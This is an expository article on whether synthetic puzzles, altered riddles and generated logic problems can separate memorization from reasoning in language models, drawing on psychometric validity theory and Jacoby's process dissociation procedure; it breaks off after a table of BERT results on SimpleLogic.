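# Construct validity of synthetic tasks used to separate memorization from reasoning in AI models

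## What it takes for a puzzle to measure reasoning

Researchers often test whether an AI system can reason by giving it puzzles. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on a very large amount of it, including a good share of published puzzles. A right answer may therefore come from working the puzzle out or from something the model has stored. To tell these apart, researchers change the puzzle and check whether the model still gets it right.

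Number sequences make a simple case. Take

1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ?

The next term is 21, since each term from the third onward is the sum of the two before it. This is the Fibonacci sequence, and it appears in countless textbooks and web pages. Now keep the rule and change the first two numbers:

3, 7, 10, 17, 27, 44, 71, ?

The answer is 115, and anyone who solved the first sequence by finding the rule should be able to solve this one too. Variants are altered items that should need the same reasoning as the originals but be less familiar. If a model gets 90 of 100 famous sequences right but only 60 of 100 variants, the accuracy drop is 30 percentage points. Whether this drop shows that the model was recalling rather than reasoning depends on how else the two sets of sequences differ and on how reasoning is defined.

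### Training, testing and contamination

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next piece of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. For reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, developers also reward correct results on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. This training does not specify how the model should arrive at an answer. The model can improve its predictions by storing frequently repeated strings and by learning rules that cover many strings.

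Researchers test the finished model on a benchmark, which is a set of items with a scoring rule, and report its accuracy, the share of items it gets right. They can see the model's answers and any working it writes out, but they can seldom search its training text because the leading developers rarely publish it.

This is why contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, is hard to rule out. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of language model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that memorized fragments of an answer, or closely related material, can also spoil a result. Even without contamination, a popular benchmark can become less informative as developers trying to beat it settle on techniques that happen to suit it.

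### Item recall, task familiarity and reasoning

A model that has seen the Fibonacci sequence thousands of times can output 21 without adding anything. This is item recall, which means producing an answer because the item, or a near copy, was in the training data. A model is much less likely to have stored the sequence that starts with 3 and 7. But "add the last two terms" is probably the best-known rule in puzzles of this sort, and a model could apply it by rote. This is task familiarity, which means doing better on a new item because the type of task, its wording or its usual rules were common in the training data. Reasoning here means reaching an answer by steps that would also work on new items and settings.

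A third sequence helps to separate habit from reasoning:

3, 7, 9, 15, 23, 37, 59, ?

Each term is now one less than the sum of the previous two, so the answer is 95. A solver who adds the last two terms out of habit will say 96.

The usual contrast between memorization and reasoning has no separate category for that solver, because it counts both item recall and task familiarity as "memorization". Most practical precautions address only item recall. Suppose a model gets the first two sequences right and fails on the third. A researcher who had used only the first two would see no drop in accuracy and might well conclude that the model reasons, even though the results are equally compatible with a strong habit. Removing every test item from the training data would not rule out the habit, since it never depended on those items.

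The contrast also suggests that an answer must come from one source or the other. It need not. Write F(n) for the nth Fibonacci number. Any sequence that starts with a and b and follows the adding rule has, from the third term on, the nth term

a × F(n − 2) + b × F(n − 1).

For the sequence starting with 3 and 7, the eighth term is 3 × 8 + 7 × 13 = 115. A solver who derives this formula and recalls the Fibonacci numbers 8 and 13 needs both reasoning and memory to get the answer. Even the usual method, adding 44 and 71, relies on memorized small sums. So evidence that a model used memorized material does not rule out reasoning. Psychologists who study human memory have long had to deal with tests in which two processes both contribute to right answers.

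### Construct validity

Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so psychologists infer it from how people perform on tests. They call an attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct it is named after.

The term "construct validity" came out of a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the concept its classic statement. Some tests can be judged by how well they predict a separate outcome. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Other tests sample a known body of material. Construct validation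 becomes necessary when neither an outcome nor a body of material fully defines what the test is meant to measure, as is the case for reasoning in language models.

Their worked example is an imaginary test X that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The figure needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. Once somebody claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, though, other explanations become relevant, such as that X measures academic ambition. Further studies can help test these explanations. In the example, X correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation. The same change happens when a researcher moves from "this model got 90 of 100 sequences right" to "this model can reason". Checking for marking errors is enough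 to support the first claim, but the second needs an argument, and psychologists and philosophers have disagreed about what form that argument should take.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to observations. A theory of reasoning might predict that those who do well on number sequences also do well on syllogisms and multi-step planning, that complicated rules are harder than simple ones, and that the first two numbers of a sequence hardly affect accuracy. A score on the sequence test measures reasoning to the extent that these predictions hold. The accuracy drop contradicts the last prediction, but it doesn't show whether the test is poor or the theory is wrong about language models, because an investigator has some freedom in choosing which part of the network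 to change when observations don't fit it.

Readers also need to share a definition of reasoning to agree on whether a puzzle measures it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if one person takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test works will convince the other that it does not. Similarly, two readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same puzzle results if only one of them counts the skilled use of a learned pattern as reasoning.

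The inferential account starts from the use people make of a score. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), held that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test as such, and that almost any kind of evidence can bear on it, including the social consequences of testing. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, later recast validation as an explicit argument. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests, lays out the argument in four steps, and the sequence test fits them easily:

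- Scoring: the marker counts 21 as right and any other number as wrong.
- Generalisation: the score on these 100 sequences stands for performance on all sequences of the kind.
- Extrapolation: performance on sequences stands for reasoning outside the test.
- Decision: someone acts on the result, for instance by giving the model a job that needs reasoning.

On this view, the drop from 90 to 60 invalidates the generalisation from famous sequences to all sequences. It does not affect the narrower claim that the model completes well-known sequences.

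Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stronger criterion. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. For the sequence test to be valid, models must have something that amounts to reasoning ability, and having more of it must cause them to score higher. If stored copies of famous sequences produced some of the 90 right answers, those answers don't measure reasoning, however well the score agrees with other tests. On this account, validation research should study the processes that lead from the attribute to the score.

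### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's view. Freiesleben finds the causal account hard to defend for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Looking inside the model for the mechanism does not resolve this, since results of that kind mostly concern narrow things, such as a famous bridge or the operation of addition, and do not extend to anything as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could instead identify the capability with the behaviour itself, but that would give up the causal claim, because good performance on one sort of task does not cause good performance on another. What remains looks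 much like a nomological network.

Messick and Kane's account avoids the question of whether reasoning really exists in the model, which Freiesleben counts as an advantage. The complaint against their account is that it concentrates on what people infer from a score and gives little help in defining what the score is supposed to measure. For a contested word like "reasoning", that definition needs the most work.

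Freiesleben proposes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities as a starting network. The theory groups narrow tasks under broader capabilities and places a general factor above them. Sequence continuation is one of several reasoning tasks, along with syllogisms and multistep search, so no single puzzle by itself could measure reasoning. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the result relates to working memory and other capabilities as the theory predicts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies similar correlational checks to fifty-six existing benchmarks. Freiesleben grants that a theory of human minds may be wrong about models, but recommends doubting the benchmark first when theory and data conflict.

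This argument is a good reason to think about the word "reasoning" before writing puzzles, but a weaker reason to leave causes aside. Whether a model recalled an answer or worked it out is a question about what produced the answer. If a group of models differed only in how many published tests they had stored, their scores on sequences, syllogisms and planning problems would rise and fall together, much as a theory of reasoning predicts, even if none of them reasoned. Freiesleben accepts that agreement with the network would not meet Borsboom's standard, and defends it as a necessary condition where causal structure exists and as partial justification where it does not. That may be enough for most purposes, but it leaves out how the answer was produced, which is what separates memorization from reasoning. Changing a puzzle and observing the effect is a small causal experiment, and it does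 not require locating reasoning inside the model. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for such experiments, rating a retest after a deliberate intervention as more powerful than one after uncontrolled experience.

A defender of the inferential account can reply that many puzzle studies do not need a full theory of reasoning. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology*, which applies Kane's approach to laboratory tasks, separates statements about the task itself from statements that treat the score as a sign of something wider. "This model continues adding sequences whatever the starting numbers" is a statement about the task, and a researcher can support it with a decent sample of sequences. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) themselves adopted Kane's approach for machine learning benchmarks, and their procedure begins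 by specifying the intended inference. Kane agreed that claims about theoretical constructs usually need the support of a nomological network, so the two accounts are less opposed than they seem.

Networks may also be hard to use in practice. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use them to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben would answer that the work is easier with language models, because it is difficult to put the same people through dozens of tests but easy to do so with a model.

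### Two threats to validity

Whichever account one prefers, a score can misrepresent a construct in two broad ways, for which Messick gives the standard names. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers too little of the construct. A test made only of adding sequences leaves out deduction, planning, and most of what people mean by finding a pattern. Bean and colleagues give a subtler case. Mathematics competitions that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on their problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

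Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant easiness is a sight-reading exam in which the musician already knows the piece, which is a form of item recall. Irrelevant difficulty arises when, for example, a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading. In the sequences, the variant requires 44 + 71 where the original requires 8 + 13, which unintentionally makes the addition harder when the goal is to test whether the model finds the rule. Such additional requirements are auxiliary demands, and strict answer formats are among the most common. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured responses, which can add difficulty.

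The drop from 90 to 60 could arise in at least two ways. One model might find the rule in 60 sequences of each set and recall the answers to 30 more of the famous ones. Another might find the rule in 90 of each set but make mistakes in the harder addition on 30 of the variants. The drop alone cannot show whether recall raised the score on the originals or addition errors lowered the score on the variants. Telling these apart requires a further control, such as giving both sets sums of equal size.

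Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power". Task familiarity raises the same difficulty. A person who has practised sequences for years is better at them, and few would deny that this person is reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl report a useful rule about coaching from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. A test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's intellectual work in school as well as the test score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only test-taking. To apply this rule to a model trained on thousands of sequences, researchers would check whether it also got better at other kinds of problems.

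### Why researchers build synthetic tasks

Old exams and published puzzles are the items most exposed to contamination. Synthetic tasks can avoid this problem because a program or a set of fixed rules generates their items, including new ones on the day of the test. The program also computes the correct answers, which removes the need for hand marking and prevents disputes over the answer key. Researchers can adjust the difficulty, for example by making a rule depend on three earlier terms instead of two. Bean and colleagues mention procedurally generated tasks as one way to keep a benchmark up to date.

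A fresh item gives some protection against item recall but does little about anything else. A program that picks two starting numbers from 1 to 99 and applies the adding rule can produce 9,801 sequences. Most of them have probably never appeared in print, but a model with the habit of adding the last two terms would get every one right. If developers train the model on output from the same program, or one like it, they will strengthen that habit.

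The program may also leave a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer without the steps the designer had in mind. After the first few terms of an adding sequence, each term is close to 1.618 times the one before it, so a solver can find the next term from the last one alone. Multiplying 13 by 1.618 and rounding gives 21, and multiplying 71 gives 115. The shortcut even gives the right answer, 95, for the sequence with the changed rule, where adding the last two terms out of habit gives 96. A change meant to expose a shortcut can therefore fail to do so.

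Adjusting a puzzle's difficulty may make it harder without requiring more reasoning. For the sequence starting with 3 and 7, asking for the fiftieth term instead of the eighth requires more arithmetic and gives an eleven-digit answer, but the rule is no harder to find.

### How benchmarks are built in practice

To find out how often benchmark builders attend to any of this, Bean and colleagues collected 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly unsuitable ones, and 29 experts then selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. The experts answered 21 questions about each. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate,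 at .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so figures that depend on judgement should be treated as approximate.

Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. This implies that only about four benchmarks in ten had a stated and widely agreed definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. For terms without a consensus, Bean and colleagues suggest at least saying what the phenomenon is not, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. That boundary is sensible, but it excludes only item recall and doesn't address task familiarity.

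Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. This is a serious omission for studies that measure accuracy drops. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both originals and variants, and a researcher tests it on 100 separate items of each, chance alone will often produce a difference of five or six points, and occasionally one above eleven. Pairing each variant with its own original usually narrows the range of chance differences, but the researcher still has to report that range.

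## Two routes to a right answer: memory tests in people and altered riddles in models

People who have just read a list containing the word "elastic" may complete the stem ela___ with it because they remember seeing it. They may also have no memory of seeing it, but think of it easily because they read it recently. Psychologists call the first, deliberate process recollection and the second an automatic influence. Both produce the same answer, just as a model can produce 21 by recalling the Fibonacci sequence or by adding 8 and 13.

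### One test for each process

In the 1980s many researchers tried to separate recollection from automatic influences by using a different kind of test for each. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988) reviewed the names researchers gave to the two kinds. In a direct test, the person is asked about a past event, such as whether a word was on a list. An indirect test makes no reference to the event. The person tries to identify a word flashed very briefly, or completes a word stem with whatever comes to mind. Having seen the word earlier still helps, and psychologists call this benefit priming. Researchers commonly treated direct tests as measures of recollection and indirect tests as measures of automatic influence.

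Some results seemed to justify this. *Larry Jacoby* (Roediger, 2026) describes an experiment that the memory researcher and his colleague Dallas published in 1981. Students answered a question about either the letters or the meaning of each word. When the answer was yes, they later recognized 51% of the words after questions about letters and 95% after questions about meaning. Priming barely changed, with earlier exposure raising the share of flashed words they could identify by 13 percentage points after questions about letters and 15 after questions about meaning.

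A result like this suggests that the two tests draw on different processes to different degrees, but it doesn't show that either test draws on only one. Balota (2026) points out in *Attention, memory and consciousness* that repeating words and spacing the repetitions affected both tests in other experiments from the paper that reported this result.

*Automatic processing influences free recall* (McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke, 2010) cites a 1984 study in which amnesic patients and a control group completed word stems. The control group produced 69% of the listed words when asked for words from the list, and 49% when asked for any word that came to mind. The patients produced 58% and 57% under the same two instructions, so asking them to remember made no real difference. Taken at face value, though, their 58% would suggest a fair amount of recollection. McCabe and colleagues suspect that automatic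 influences also account for much of the control group's 69%.

A test is process-pure if only one process can produce a right answer. Jacoby argued that no memory test is process-pure, and in 1991 he proposed estimating how much each process contributes within a single task.

### The process dissociation procedure

Jacoby's process dissociation procedure uses two sets of instructions. On the inclusion test, people complete each stem with a word from the list or, if they can't, with the first word that comes to mind. On the exclusion test, they must use a word that was not on the list. Recollection helps them produce the listed word "elastic" on the inclusion test and avoid it on the exclusion test, while an automatic influence pushes them towards "elastic" on both.

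Let R be the probability that a person recollects a listed word, and A the probability that the word comes to mind automatically. On the inclusion test, people give the listed word if they recollect it, or if they fail to recollect it but it comes to mind anyway:

I = R + A(1 − R).

On the exclusion test, they give it only if they fail to recollect it and it comes to mind:

E = A(1 − R).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = I − E, and dividing E by 1 − R gives A = E/(1 − R).

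Suppose people give the listed word for 61% of stems on the inclusion test and 36% on the exclusion test. Then recollection is R = 0.61 − 0.36 = 0.25, and automatic influence is A = 0.36/0.75 = 0.48. Using the inclusion score to measure recollection would overstate it more than twofold. The exclusion score understates automatic influence because recollection removes a quarter of the cases where the word would have come to mind.

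A also includes chance completions, since some people complete ela___ with "elastic" without having seen the list. Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, assume that the rate of these completions, the baseline, simply adds to the effect of reading the list. If the baseline were 0.35, reading the list would account for only 0.13 of A's 0.48.

Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas tried the method on word stems in *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Influences of Memory* (1993). Some people read the list while also monitoring a series of digits. They later completed stems with listed words equally often on both tests, which puts R at about zero, but still more often than the baseline. People who read the list with full attention had a much higher R but a nearly identical estimate of A, so distraction had removed recollection and left the automatic influence largely unchanged.

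Lindsay and Jacoby extended the idea to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. Reading the word and seeing the ink lead to the same response when "red" is printed in red ink, and to different responses when "blue" is printed in red ink. The items therefore create the agreement or conflict that the instructions create in the word-stem experiments. A deadline forced people to answer fast enough to make errors. According to Balota, the estimated contribution of word reading was 0.56 when word and ink matched on most trials and 0.30 when they mostly did not, while the estimates for colour naming were 0.84 and 0.88, respectively. In a further experiment, the estimate for word reading fell from 0.53 to 0.27, and the estimate for colour naming stayed just under 0.6.

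### Are the two processes independent?

Multiplying A by 1 − R is correct only if the processes are independent, meaning that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person recollects it. Curran and Hintzman challenged this assumption in 1995. *In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Toth and Begg, 1997) summarizes the objection that correlations between the processes across items could make the method underestimate automatic influences enough to produce spurious dissociations.

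Suppose, for example, that half the words have R = 0.5 and A = 0.8, and the other half have R = 0 and A = 0.2, so the true average of A is 0.5. The inclusion score is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55, and the exclusion score is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.30. The formulas give R = 0.25, which is right, and A = 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, which is too low. If distraction then reduces R to zero and lowers the true average of A to 0.40, the estimate of A is 0.40 with and without distraction. A researcher would wrongly conclude that distraction doesn't affect automatic influences.

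Jacoby and Shrout replied that the correlations Curran and Hintzman reported arise from averaging over items or people, whereas the equations concern one person's response to one item. A later analysis that modelled people and items separately supported Jacoby and Shrout. Curran and Hintzman had also found that longer study raised recollection but, oddly, lowered the automatic estimate. Jacoby reproduced this result with their instructions and attributed it to people generating a word first and then checking whether it was on the list. Recollection then acts only on words that have already come to mind, so the two processes cannot be independent. When the instructions discouraged this strategy, the results fitted the independence assumption again. Researchers still take precautions against such strategies. *Aging and episodic memory specificity* always gave the exclusion test after the inclusion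 test, so that habits people developed for excluding words would not spread to the inclusion test.

The strongest support for the assumption is that studies have repeatedly found the expected pattern. Balota cites a review of 20 studies in which distraction, ageing and time pressure changed estimates of recollection by 0.24 on average and estimates of the automatic component by 0.002. But *Level of processing and the process-dissociation procedure* reports two word-stem experiments in which deeper processing of the words was associated with lower automatic estimates, and Moran and Goshen-Gottstein (2015) argue in *Old processes, new perspectives* that familiarity and recollection are correlated.

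So the exact values of R and A should be treated with some caution. A simpler inference doesn't assume independence. If people give listed words on the exclusion test more often than the baseline, something other than recollection must be making those words more likely, because recollection could only have made them rarer. Debner and Jacoby use this argument to establish that unconscious perception exists before they try to measure it.

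### Task impurity

Research on executive functions, the abilities people use to control their own thinking, has a related difficulty called task impurity. Psychologists use the Stroop task to measure how well people suppress a habitual response, but scores also depend on reading speed and colour vision. A person needs several abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which one was lacking. Recollection and automatic influence, by contrast, are alternative routes to the answer.

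Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, dealt with this by using three tasks for each of three abilities: suppressing habitual responses, switching between tasks and updating working memory. They gave all nine tasks to 137 students and used a statistical model to extract what the three tasks for each ability had in common. Colour vision matters in the Stroop task but hardly at all in one where people must look away from a flash, so it mostly drops out of what those tasks share. The three abilities were correlated but distinct.

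With language models, the same approach could remove auxiliary demands that differ from task to task. It is less suited to removing memorization, because if all the tasks come from published sources, prior exposure may be part of what they have in common. Separating recall from reasoning requires items on which the two lead to different answers.

### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made such items by changing a few words in each of 30 riddles from the internet to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The stock answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because a night has passed. Another riddle asks which of three doors is safest, and the answer is the one with a lion that hasn't eaten in three years, since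 the lion must be dead. In the altered version the lion hasn't eaten in three days, and the safest door is another one, which leads to an empty room.

These altered riddles call for a different kind of reasoning from the originals, so they are not variants in the usual sense. Either recalling the stock answer or working out the trick solves the original riddle, but the stock answer is usually wrong for the altered one. Logic puzzles that swap the roles of truth-tellers and liars have the same design, as does the number sequence in which habitually adding the last two terms gives 96 instead of the correct 95.

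The study covered nine models from six developers. Each model answered every item ten times, in separate sessions, giving 5,400 responses. The models had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and none used extended reasoning. A further model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers and classified them as inventive or literal. It agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 240.

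On average, the models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Of their errors on the altered riddles, 90.8% were inventive answers to questions that needed a literal one. One hundred adults at Princeton University, who each answered three riddles of each kind, showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% right on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. These figures come from a lenient answer key that Fascendini and colleagues adopted after noticing that some items had more than one valid answer. Their stricter, preregistered key gave the same pattern.

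The human scores are most useful as a check on difficulty. If the altered riddles were confusing or their answers debatable, people should have struggled with them too. The scores are weaker evidence of whether people or models are better at riddles, because people had no time limit. The analysis also excluded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorized.

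To measure memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored the continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words, in order, that it shared with the real ending, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. In a pilot, the first 20% of a riddle was often too little to identify it, while the text after the first 60% was mostly a stock question such as "How is that possible?"

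| Model | Originals continued near-verbatim | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
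| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Models that had memorized more riddles also solved more of the originals, with a rank correlation of .88. With only nine models, this could mean that stronger models are better at both. A more informative analysis compared individual riddles, adjusting for differences in overall accuracy between models and between riddles. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the real text, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84), and its odds of solving the altered riddle were 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90). Starting from the average scores, that is roughly a rise from 85% to 89% on the original and a fall from 51% to 44% on the altered riddle.

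### Why opposite effects say more than a drop

Recall of the stock answer explains why a model would do worse on an altered riddle the better it knows the original. The 34-point drop alone could have other causes, since the models might be poor at literal questions or the new wording might be awkward, but neither would explain this pattern. Differences in general ability don't explain it either, because a more capable model should do better on both versions. The causal account of validity requires evidence of this kind.

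However, the continuation test measures memory for a riddle's wording, which is only a proxy for memory of its answer. No one randomly assigned riddles to models either, so some other feature of the riddles a particular model knows well might explain the result.

Item recall probably doesn't fully explain the drop in scores, either. Qwen3.5 reproduced one of the 30 riddles near-verbatim and Llama 3.3 reproduced three, yet both lost more than 20 points on the altered versions. Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many of the others, so it may have stored their answers without the exact wording. Task familiarity could also have contributed, if the models learned to look for a trick in anything that sounds like a riddle. The label "inventive" covers both recalled stock answers and newly invented tricks, so it doesn't distinguish item recall from task familiarity. Counting how often the wrong answer was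 exactly the stock answer to the original riddle would help separate them.

Memorizing a riddle doesn't have to cause errors on the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued as many of the original riddles near-verbatim as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it got 86.0% of the altered riddles right, against 34.6% for Claude. Both models scored above 95% on the originals, so a test of only the originals would have missed this difference.

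### Is it reasonable to expect a trick?

Most riddle-like questions in a model's training data probably do contain a trick, and "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining. On this reading, answering as if there were a trick was reasonable. Fascendini and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether this is called pattern matching or rational inference, because either way the models did not check whether the content of the question called for a trick.

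That seems right for answers that conflict with the question. A solver who expects a trick can still notice that three days without food won't kill a lion. The lenient key also accepted some inventive answers that fit the altered wording, such as a horse named Sunday that leaves on a Monday, so a model that expected a trick could still get the point. And people, who know what riddles are like, gave inventive answers to only 11.6% of the altered items. But each person saw both kinds of riddle in a mixed order and could learn that some had no trick, while the models saw every item in isolation. People's answers to the first item they saw would give a fairer comparison.

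The memorization result also counts against the explanation that solvers expect tricks in general, because that expectation should apply to obscure riddles as much as to famous ones. It doesn't rule out the possibility that a solver who knows the original well takes the altered wording for a slip and answers the question the person presumably meant to ask. The better the solver knows the riddle, the more confidently they will make this correction, so this explanation predicts the same odds ratios as recall does. People often correct each other's slips this way, and it is usually helpful.

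Researchers could test this by telling the models that the wording is exact and that some of the questions have no trick. If accuracy recovered, the earlier errors probably came from guesses about what the asker meant. If the models still gave stock answers, that would be much better evidence that recall interferes even after a warning.

### What carries over from people to models

Such a warning would also make the riddle study more like Jacoby's exclusion test, in which people know they must avoid the listed words. When they produce one anyway, their control has failed. The models received no instructions about strategy, so their stock answers show only that they did not set the familiar riddle aside, not that they were unable to.

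Fascendini and colleagues do not use Jacoby's equations, and applying them to the average scores shows why they would be hard to trust here. In these equations, R is the probability of working a riddle out, and A is the probability of producing a riddle-style answer from memory or habit. If the inclusion score is accuracy on the originals, 0.849, and the exclusion score is the share of altered riddles given a wrong inventive answer, about 0.448, then R = 0.40 and A = 0.75.

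These equations assume that working the riddle out takes priority whenever it succeeds. In the Stroop version, Lindsay and Jacoby gave priority to the automatic process, so people name the ink colour only when the word has not already determined their response. Applying that assumption to the riddles makes A the difference in accuracy between originals and altered riddles, 0.849 − 0.507 = 0.34, and R becomes 0.507/0.66 = 0.77. Changing which process takes priority therefore nearly doubles the estimate of reasoning, and the accuracy figures alone don't show which assumption suits language models.

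Both calculations also assume that a riddle is as easy to work out in one version as in the other. This is plausible for word stems, where only the instructions change, but hard to believe for the riddles, because people found the altered ones much easier. It is also doubtful that the two routes are independent, since a model may well produce the stock answer first and then check it against the question, the strategy Jacoby blamed for the odd results with word stems.

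The tests also differ in how much researchers control exposure. Jacoby's team chose which words each person read and could compare them with words the person had not read. Researchers who test a finished model have to estimate what it has memorized, unless they train it further on items they choose.

Some of the method transfers easily to models. Debner and Jacoby define conscious control as selective responding, meaning whether people can give a word when the instructions call for it and withhold it when they don't. This definition works for a model without any claim about consciousness. Models can also answer the same riddle many times from a fresh start, whereas a person who has completed a stem once will remember doing so. Researchers could therefore estimate the two routes separately for each riddle and avoid much of the averaging that complicated the debate about independence.

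Researchers could also try a counterpart to the distraction experiment by letting a model write out long working before it answers. This should help it work riddles out without changing what it has stored. If the model then got more altered riddles right and continued the originals just as closely as before, that would be good evidence that the two routes are separable. If accuracy on the altered riddles stayed low, more time to reason would not be enough to stop the model from giving the familiar answer.

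## Logic problems that can be answered from surface statistics

Researchers can rule out item recall by training a model themselves on items they generate and testing it on items they know it has not seen. The model may still have learned to get the answers right without using the procedure the items were meant to require.

### SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied this with SimpleLogic, a family of generated logic problems. Each problem gives some facts about a person called Alice and some if-then rules, then asks whether a further statement about her follows. Here is a small problem of this kind:

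- Facts: Alice is brave. Alice is quiet.
- Rules: If brave, then kind. If kind and quiet, then tidy. If tidy and rude, then loud.
- Query: Is Alice tidy?

A solver can answer any such problem by forward chaining, which means repeatedly going through the rules and adding every conclusion whose conditions are already established. The first round adds "kind", because Alice is brave. The second adds "tidy", because she is kind and quiet, so "tidy" is true. The third adds nothing, since no fact or rule makes her rude. "Loud" would be false, because anything that does not follow counts as false. The depth of a problem is roughly the number of rounds it takes, which is two here.

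The real problems have 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules and a depth of at most 6. The program combines the adjectives at random, so knowing what "brave" means doesn't help.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model that reads a whole text at once and, in this test, outputs only true or false. It has 12 layers, or stages of processing. They first proved that BERT was large enough for the task, because otherwise its size might have explained a failure. To do this, they worked out by hand, without training, values for the network's internal numbers that make it perform forward chaining. The first layer stores each rule with slots for up to three conditions and a conclusion. Each later layer carries out a round of chaining by copying "proved" marks from conclusions to the matching conditions in other rules, then marking a conclusion as proved if all its conditions are. A network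 with n layers can handle n − 2 rounds, so BERT can handle ten, more than any SimpleLogic problem needs. They also built this network, and it made no errors.

The proof shows that a correct setting exists, but training might not find it.

### Two ways to sample the same problems

More than 99.99% of all possible SimpleLogic problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so Zhang and colleagues could not draw problems uniformly and used two other methods. In the rules-first method, they chose how many adjectives, facts and rules there would be, filled them in at random and then computed the answer. In the labels-first method, they first decided which adjectives were true of Alice, then picked facts and rules that agreed with those decisions. Either method can produce any of these problems, and forward chaining solves them all.

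They generated 560,000 problems by each method, with equal numbers at every depth, and trained BERT on each set and on a mixture of the two. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model answered correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
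| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Random guessing would score 50%. A researcher who had tested each model only on new problems from the generator that produced its training data would have seen almost perfect scores and probably concluded that BERT had learned to deduce.

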